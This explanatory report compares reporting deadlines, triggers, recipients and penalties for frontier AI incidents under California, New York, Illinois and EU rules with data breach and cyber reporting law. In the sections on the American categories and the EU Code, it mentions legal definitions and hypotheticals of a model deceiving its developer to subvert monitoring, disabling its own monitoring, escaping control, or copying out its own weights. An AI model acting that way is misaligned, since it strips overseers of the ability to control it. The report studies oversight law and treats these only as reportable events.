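# Frontier AI incident reporting deadlines compared with data breach and cyber incident reporting rules

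## What is a reporting deadline made of, and how did breach reporting begin?

An incident reporting law requires an organisation to tell someone, usually a government office, when something has gone seriously wrong, and sets a deadline for doing so. Companies that hold personal data have worked under such laws since 2003, when California's took effect, and many operators of pipelines, power grids and telephone networks are covered by separate ones. Lawmakers have recently placed similar requirements on companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. California gives those companies 15 days from discovery to report a serious incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York will give them 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. European Union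 rules allow 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

The systems in question are called frontier models. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, often over months, until the model performs well on its training data. The amount of arithmetic this takes is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations per second about three years. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold is a frontier developer.

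New York's deadline is shorter than California's usual 15 days, but California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The two states also start counting from different events. Ranking the rules therefore requires comparing each part of a reporting duty, not just the number of days.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A lease clause that requires a tenant to report water leaks can have the same nine parts as a national cybersecurity statute.

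| Part | What it settles | In the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Which people or companies carry the duty | The tenant who signed, not a guest who notices the leak |
| Reporting threshold | How bad an event must be | Water coming through a ceiling counts; a dripping tap does not |
| Clock start | The event from which the time runs | The tenant sees a stain, or a plumber confirms a burst pipe |
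| Reporting window | How long the time is | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | The managing agent, not the neighbour downstairs |
| Required content | What the report must contain | Which room, since when, and whether the water is off |
| Later updates | What must follow | The plumber's findings, within a week |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see it | The agent may not show it to other tenants |
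| Penalty | What silence or lateness costs | The tenant pays for damage an earlier call would have prevented |

The length of a reporting window means little unless you know when the clock starts. Suppose one lease requires tenants to report a leak within 24 hours of a plumber confirming it, and another within three days of the first stain. If the plumber comes on the fourth day, the report is due on day five under the "24-hour" lease and on day three under the "three-day" lease. California and New York differ in a similar way. California counts from discovery of the incident. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York counts from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The gap between these starting points depends on how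 long a company takes to understand what it has found.

The threshold can matter more than either. A one-hour deadline that applies only to floods that bring down a ceiling will produce very few reports, while a one-month deadline that applies to every drip will produce hundreds.

Confidentiality and penalties affect whether companies report at all. In the record of a September 2021 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2021), a rural broadband association said small carriers needed confidence that what they reported would not lead to lawsuits or regulatory action. Claroty, which sells industrial security products, argued for penalties in the same record. It wrote that reporting an attack damages a company's reputation, so without penalties executives will too often decide to fix the problem quietly. Both arguments are plausible, and they are compatible because a law can protect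 the contents of reports and also penalize companies that fail to report.

### What the reports are for, and who receives them

Lawmakers want incident reports for different reasons, and the reasons call for different deadlines.

In an emergency, a report is most useful in the first hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires notice of a successful cyberattack within one hour, and US federal agencies must report their own security incidents within the same time, according to Just Security's *Congress Debates Cyber Incident Reporting Deadlines in the NDAA*. Speed matters especially when an attacker has got in through a shared supplier, because the supplier's other customers can search their own networks once they know what to look for. These early reports can be rough, and the same article notes that law enforcement agencies such as the FBI want to hear early even at the risk of wrong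 information.

Warning the people affected takes longer because the organization must first find out who they are. If it sent notices on the first day, it would have to notify every customer, and most of them may have lost nothing. A public notice may also alert the thief, so breach laws commonly let the police delay it for a time. But people can't protect themselves by closing an account or watching for fraud until they receive the notice.

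Reports also let a government learn, over years, what tends to go wrong. The 2021 House bill would have required the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to publish anonymized findings from its reports every quarter. Claroty's letter cited the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and publishes their causes, as the model. A hurried first notice is of little help for this purpose, because analysts need complete accounts in a common form and can wait weeks for them. They also want reports of minor incidents, whereas emergency responders would prefer to receive only what they must act on.

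The recipients differ as well. The European Union's breach rule for telecoms companies, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 611/2013* (2013), requires different information for the regulator and for customers. The regulator's list has more than a dozen items, including the storage media involved and the security measures in place. Customers get a shorter notice, in plain language, with advice on what to do, and the company may not use it to advertise. Investors, a third audience, care whether an event is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A two-week factory shutdown may well be material even if nobody's data has leaked. Notices to investors are also public, so attackers can read them.

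Reports under the new AI laws go to government offices. California's *SB 53* exempts its reports from the state's public records law, so affected people and investors learn nothing from the filing itself.

### From "without unreasonable delay" to 72 hours

Modern breach notification began as a consumer protection measure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) opens with findings about identity theft. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 cases in 2000, up 108 percent from the year before, and the state attorney general had advised that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. The law required businesses and state agencies to notify affected residents, but not a regulator. It applied only to breaches of an unencrypted name together with a social security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number with its access code. Customers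 injured by a violation could sue.

California's law set no fixed deadline. It required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", allowing for the needs of the police and the time it took to determine the scope of the breach and repair the system. Every other state eventually passed a breach law, as did the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Virgin Islands, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*.

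The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025) blamed the open-ended standard for notices that reached consumers months or even years after the breach. Those delays are counted from the breach itself, so they don't separate companies that discovered an intrusion late from companies that knew and waited, and only the second group filed late. California switched to fixed limits in January 2026. By then 21 states had set periods of between 30 and 60 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Likely to Soon Require Data Breach Notifications*. The law firm's note also warns that investigators can need weeks just to establish the scope of an incident.

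Europe set deadlines in hours much sooner. Telecoms operators there had been under a general duty to report breaches since 2011, and the 2013 regulation required them to report each one within 24 hours of detecting it, "in order to maximise its confinement", according to the Commission's announcement (WiredGov, 2013). They had to report every breach, however small. But suspecting a breach did not count as detecting it, and the 24 hours began only once the company knew enough "to make a meaningful notification". A company that still lacked some details could send a short first notice and complete it within three days, an early case of staged reporting. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since extended the deadline in its version to 72 hours.

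The 72-hour deadline came out of the negotiations over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. The Commission had proposed 24 hours, where feasible, for personal data breaches in every sector. Pinsent Masons reported criticism of the plan and a leaked paper from the member states' working party that would have limited the duty to breaches likely to affect people severely. The European Parliament's lead negotiator, Jan Philipp Albrecht, proposed 72 hours instead, according to IAPP's *Albrecht Report on the Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation Revisited* (2013). The final text, which has applied since May 2018, is looser than the Commission's proposal on both the deadline and the threshold for reporting. It gives companies 72 hours from when they become aware of a breach and does not require them to report breaches unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company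 that misses the deadline must explain why, and it may supply information in phases, according to the preamble in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*.

The SolarWinds espionage campaign prompted open debate in the United States in 2021 over how long the reporting deadline should be. Intruders had hidden malicious code in a software company's updates to reach its customers. The security firm FireEye found the intrusion in its own network and disclosed it. SC Magazine's *Stakeholders hammer at details of CISA incident notification bill* pointed out that FireEye had no obligation to do so. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chaired the September hearing, said she had been struck by how lucky the country was that FireEye came forward.

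Congress considered competing bills. One Senate bill would have required a report within 24 hours of confirming an actual or potential intrusion. The House bill would have barred CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours after confirmation. A second Senate bill would have required companies to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred.

Supporters of 72 hours gave several reasons:

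- Victims usually need outside specialists to analyse a breach and are dealing with a business crisis at the same time. Ronald Bushar of FireEye said that a reasonable interval would limit false alarms and contradictory information.
- A 24-hour rule, according to Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, would pull staff away from the first stages of the response and yield premature, probably mistaken reports.
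- Companies already knew the number. Claroty's letter called it the general expectation that the GDPR had established, and some defence contractors were under a 72-hour rule too.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, disagreed and told senators that reports should ideally come within 24 hours of detection, so the clock would start before an incident was confirmed. A Senate aide quoted in The Hill's *Industry lobbies Congress to extend notification timeline after cybersecurity incidents* called the House timetable "ridiculous" because an attack could spread and do enormous damage in three days. Electric cooperatives and public power companies opposed any new mandate for their sector and complained that the bills treated a utility with 250 customers like one with millions.

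Most of the arguments for 72 hours came from companies that would have to file the reports or from firms that sell them security services, which is a reason for some caution. Their practical points still seem sound, but they support a window longer than a day and do not show that 72 hours is better than 60 or 96. Congress took the figure from precedent and adopted it in March 2022 in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The clock starts when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* (2022) explains. The act set a separate 24-hour window for reporting ransom payments. In ITPro's *US law passed forcing companies to report cyber attacks, ransomware payments*, Gary Peters, one of the Senate sponsors, said the aims were to warn others, prepare for widespread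 effects and get essential systems running again, which are all emergency purposes.

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule to inform investors about cyber incidents. Listed companies must publicly disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

### Why government may not hear of an AI incident

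The SolarWinds breach came to light because one victim chose to disclose it. With frontier AI, the government may depend even more on the company involved to report an incident. California's law covers four kinds of incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises them: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, injury or major property damage caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Outsiders would notice a death or a wrecked building, although they might not trace it to a model. But a model may evade its safeguards during a test on the developer's own computers, before any customer has used it, and the only evidence may be in the company's logs.

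California's drafters evidently had such cases in mind. According to the text CounselStack reproduces, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, treats it as obvious that governments need to be alerted to these incidents. The state has also opened a channel for any member of the public to report one. An employee might use it, but an outsider would seldom know of anything to report.

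## What must frontier AI developers report, and by when?

California's law on frontier models has applied since 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026. The three state laws define a reportable incident almost identically but set different deadlines. The European rules cover many more kinds of harm. However, their best-known deadlines for frontier models come from a voluntary code of practice.

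### The four categories the American states share

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

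- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

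All but the last require actual harm. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. But if a foreign intelligence service copies them, the developer has to report a critical safety incident only once the theft has led to a death or an injury and, in practice, someone has connected the two.

The statute likewise covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary also lists major property damage. A model that escaped its operators' control and wiped a bank's records would fall outside the category.

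Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, and there the sums are very large. The statute defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
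- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" leaves unclear how much harm must occur before a report is due. It may require a report only when casualties exceed 50 or damage exceeds a billion dollars, or it may cover any harm from a risk that could have grown that large. If a model carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight and caused $200 million in damage, the developer would not have to report it to the state under the first reading but might have to under the second.

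The deception category is the only one that covers a danger before it has hurt anyone, and it has two conditions. First, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer need not report deception during such a test, but a model that disables its own monitoring during ordinary coding work could qualify. Second, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgment first.

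In its findings for SB 53, the legislature described incident reports as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The law's definition of an incident is narrow by comparison, because most of it covers deaths and injuries that have already occurred.

The same act protects certain employees who disclose dangers, and its definition of stolen weights for that purpose covers thefts that damage property. The protected employees can therefore include people whose job is to guard against thefts that their employer would never have to report.

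New York and Illinois adopted all four categories almost word for word, so the states differ mainly in timing, recipients and penalties.

### California's 15 days

California's 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The 24-hour notice, for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, goes to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It need not go to the Office of Emergency Services.

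The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must first fit one of the four categories. Stolen weights that have injured nobody do not fit, however dangerous the thieves are. The rule is mostly useful while an incident is still going on, for instance when one person has died and others are in danger. The statute also makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether a company that has already called the police must still file with the Office, though a careful company would do both.

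A report has to include only four short items, among them the date of the incident and whether it involved internal use. The developer need not give the cause, the number of victims or its response. It may amend the report if it learns more, but no follow-up report is required. The Office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public.

Although reports are exempt from California's public records law, the Office or the state attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Very few companies train models above the computing threshold, so anonymity may be hard to preserve, and the Office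 may publish little as a result.

Besides incident reports, large frontier developers must send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries might include a near miss that falls below the reporting threshold, if the company has assessed it.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The statute sets no daily charge for late filing, so the same cap applies whether a report is a week late or never filed.

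### New York's 72 hours

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment with the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and replaced most of the original text with language from California's law.

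The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Both states require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger.

Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office may pass them to other government bodies, including the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Reports and any copies the office forwards are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The office's own annual public reports begin on 1 January 2028.

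In New York, as in California, a developer may amend its first report but need not follow it up. But New York's office can write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information", so it could require follow-up reports without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office no comparable power and mentions regulations by the Office only as a way to recognize federal rules.

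New York also requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement that identifies its major owners and names three contacts for official inquiries. These developers together pay the office's running costs. A developer that fails to file the statement can be fined 1,000 dollars a day, but the act sets no daily fine for late incident reports. Only large frontier developers can be penalized for late reports, as in California, and only the attorney general can seek those penalties.

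### Illinois's start date

Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred, according to the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's window is the same length. In New York the window can also start from a formal determination, but the Illinois law does not include that option. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate approved the bill 52 to 5 and the House then passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

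The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The report must contain the date, the reasons and a short description. The official form will also have a field for whether the incident involved internal use, but the statute doesn't list that among the items a developer must report. Here too, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

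The Illinois act's section on incidents has no date of its own, so it should apply from the day the act takes effect, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and LegiScan both give as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028, but in the enrolled text that date applies to two other duties, the published safety framework and the annual independent audit. A company that planned around 2028 would risk missing a year of reporting.

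As in New York, only large frontier developers face penalties, of up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one.

From January, a company whose model is available in California, New York and Illinois will have to make its first report within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline will matter less. That deadline could still matter for an unreleased model. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover an incident involving a model run on servers in Texas and supervised from San Francisco. Illinois's reporting section has no such limit, although a company might challenge the state's power to regulate conduct in other states.

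None of the three acts bars a state from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The rural broadband association that testified to Congress in 2021 wanted such protection for cyber reports. The acts keep frontier developers' reports confidential from the public, but the attorney general who may read a report is also the official who can sue.

### When a federal rule can replace a state report

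Each state act allows a federal rule to stand in for its own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The designated document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer then declares to the Office that it intends to comply by following the designated document.

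Once the Office designates a federal rule, meeting that rule counts as meeting California's, and breaking it counts as breaking California's. The state attorney general could therefore sue a large developer for missing a federal deadline. If the federal rule later weakens and no longer passes the tests, the Office must revoke the designation.

A qualifying rule need not require any report to California, so the state could keep its power to punish late reports without ever receiving one. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers who use the federal route to send copies of their reports to its office at the same time as they report to federal authorities.

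Under Illinois's clause, complying with the federal rule counts as complying with the whole act, while in California and New York it counts only for incident reporting. Illinois's clause is also harder to satisfy, because the federal rule must require independent audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The audits required by Illinois's own law, which start in 2028, are narrower. They check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, so they would cover a company's plan for handling incidents but would not directly test whether it had reported them.

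Because guidance documents are eligible, a federal agency could in principle create a substitute without an act of Congress. A general cyber incident rule would probably not qualify. The 2022 federal act on critical infrastructure, for example, covers cyber incidents and ransom payments, which would be hard to describe as a standard for catastrophic risk from frontier models. Recent federal pressure on the states has instead come through a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. IAPP described the RAISE Act as the first major state AI bill to pass since that order.

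SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might prevent the developer from reporting an incident. New York and Illinois have no equivalent provision. A report filed with the EU cannot replace a state report, because the clauses cover only federal rules.

### Europe's general duty and the code that adds the numbers

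Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where applicable to national authorities. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. Those with systemic risk have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

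The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum like the American thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars. If a conversation with a chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, the provider could have to report it in Europe, but in California, New York and Illinois it would have to do so only if the death also involved loss of control of the model or another of the four categories.

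Article 55 sets no number of days. The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code, and its Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. Companies that sign agree to send a first report within these limits:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
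- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. They also apply when the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances but does not list any.

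The Code gives developers five times as long to report a death as to report a failure of the power grid. Its deadlines follow the same order as those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, but the Code adds one for cybersecurity. One plausible reason for the order is that a failing grid can harm more people every hour, so authorities gain more from early notice.

The five-day limit is the largest difference from American law. All three state definitions exclude a theft of weights that has hurt nobody, while the Code expressly mentions stolen weights. But the Code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, and the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that a theft without further consequences is not a serious incident. The AI Office could answer that the theft is itself serious harm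 to property, and that Commitment 9 would hardly mention weights if their loss did not count. The Office's argument seems stronger, but the wording leaves room for the company's.

A first report under the Code is also much fuller than an American one. It must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the material available on its role;
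- what the company has done or plans to do about it;
- what the company recommends that the authorities do.

If the company lacks some of this information, it says so in the report. Later reports must add a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. They must also add any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The Code is the clearest case of staged reporting among the AI rules. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If a company learns on 1 March that someone has stolen a model's weights, its first report is due by 6 March. If it files that day, the next is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. An incident counts as resolved once the company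 has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The company will usually be the first to decide when that is. A slow repair delays the final report, though the company must keep sending updates in the meantime.

A company can cover several similar incidents within the reporting period in one set of reports, provided it meets the deadlines for the first incident. It must keep records for at least five years.

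The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to identifying incidents but does not specify where they should look. A company with weak monitoring may therefore find few incidents to report.

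### Who signed, and what binds the others

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Meta and two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

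A company that does not sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and tell the AI Office what measures it has taken. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the same conditions would then apply to them.

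Meta's legal deadline is therefore "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. California's 2002 breach law used a very similar phrase, and legislators there later blamed that open standard for notices that arrived months late. The European rule has some advantage because the Code supplies a benchmark. A company that reports stolen weights after six weeks will have to explain why it needed so much longer than the five days its competitors accepted. But the benchmark is persuasive, not binding, and a company could reasonably justify taking somewhat longer.

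Even for companies that signed the Code, the five-day limit is a voluntary commitment rather than a law. The infringement the Commission can punish is failing to report without undue delay under Article 55, though a missed Code deadline would be strong evidence of that failure. In the FAQ, the Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code, and to show some patience with companies that had not fully implemented their commitments immediately after signing.

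The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is one million dollars per violation.

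To reassure companies that might hesitate to report, the Commission says in its guidance that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compares this with data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that the principle has not yet been proven in practice.

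### High-risk systems and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 73 covers finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, which fall under Article 55. It applies to providers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

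One event can trigger both articles. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model and the tool unlawfully rejects applicants on a large scale, the company would report under Article 73, and OpenAI might have to report under Article 55 for the model's part in it. The Code calls for signatories to open reporting channels for companies that build on their models, but these don't replace the companies' own reporting duties.

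In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify it. The package postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

It is less clear whether Article 73 moved with them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents as applying to embedded products from 2 August 2026, rather than the later date. The conflict may arise because the Act puts Article 73 in a chapter on monitoring after sale, apart from the design and documentation requirements that most summaries of the postponement describe. If the incident duty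 did begin in August, it is hard to see how it would work before the rest of the high-risk rules apply. The later dates are probably the better guide to when regular reporting will start, but a provider whose system causes a death would be unwise to rely on them.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and over AI systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems in either category must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Other providers report to national market surveillance authorities. A frontier developer that sells a high-risk product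 built on its own model would deal mainly with the AI Office for both, though the reporting deadlines and required content would still differ.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "large" means a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the four categories come from the American definition of a critical safety incident.

| Rule and start date | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient | Later reports | Maximum penalty |
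|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional amendment | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Same four categories | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Office within the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional amendment; the office may add requirements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
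| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027 | Same four categories | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional amendment | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No fixed schedule | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
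| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9, for signatories | Serious incident, with stolen weights and cyberattacks named expressly | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | None of its own; Article 55 fines apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, start date unclear: August 2026 for embedded products on one reading, otherwise December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | National authority, or the AI Office for systems under its exclusive authority | Complete report after an incomplete first one | Mainly for member states to set |

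## What do European data breach and cybersecurity rules require?

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, sets a single 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. Three later laws cover cybersecurity at infrastructure operators, financial firms, and makers of software and connected devices. All three require reporting in stages, with the first notice usually due within a day.

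### The GDPR's single deadline

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must report a personal data breach to its national data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data is used.

European rules set a low threshold for reporting a data breach. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that a personal data breach is any breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. Emailing a patient list to the wrong address counts, as does ransomware that locks a firm out of its payroll data. The controller must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an employee leaves a laptop on a train, strong encryption may reduce the risk enough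 that no report is required.

The notice must describe:

- the kind of breach, with rough numbers of people and records where possible;
- a contact at the company;
- the likely consequences;
- what the company has done or proposes to do.

Information provided in phases must follow "without undue further delay", but the article sets no dates for later instalments. A late notice must explain the delay, so the authority learns from the notice itself that it is late. A processor (a company that handles data on someone else's behalf, such as a payroll service) must report to the controller without undue delay, but the article sets no limit in hours.

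Article 33 also requires the controller to keep a record of every breach, including those it decided not to report. The record must cover the facts, effects and remedy so that the authority can check compliance, including for unreported breaches. SB 53 does not require frontier developers to log events they judge to be below its threshold.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must do so in plain language and without undue delay, but there is no deadline in hours. It need not tell them if encryption made the data unreadable or if later measures have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The authority can overrule a controller that decides not to tell people, because it is told about more breaches than the public is. For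 example, a controller might report the theft of names and email addresses only to the authority, but would also tell patients about a leak of their psychiatric records.

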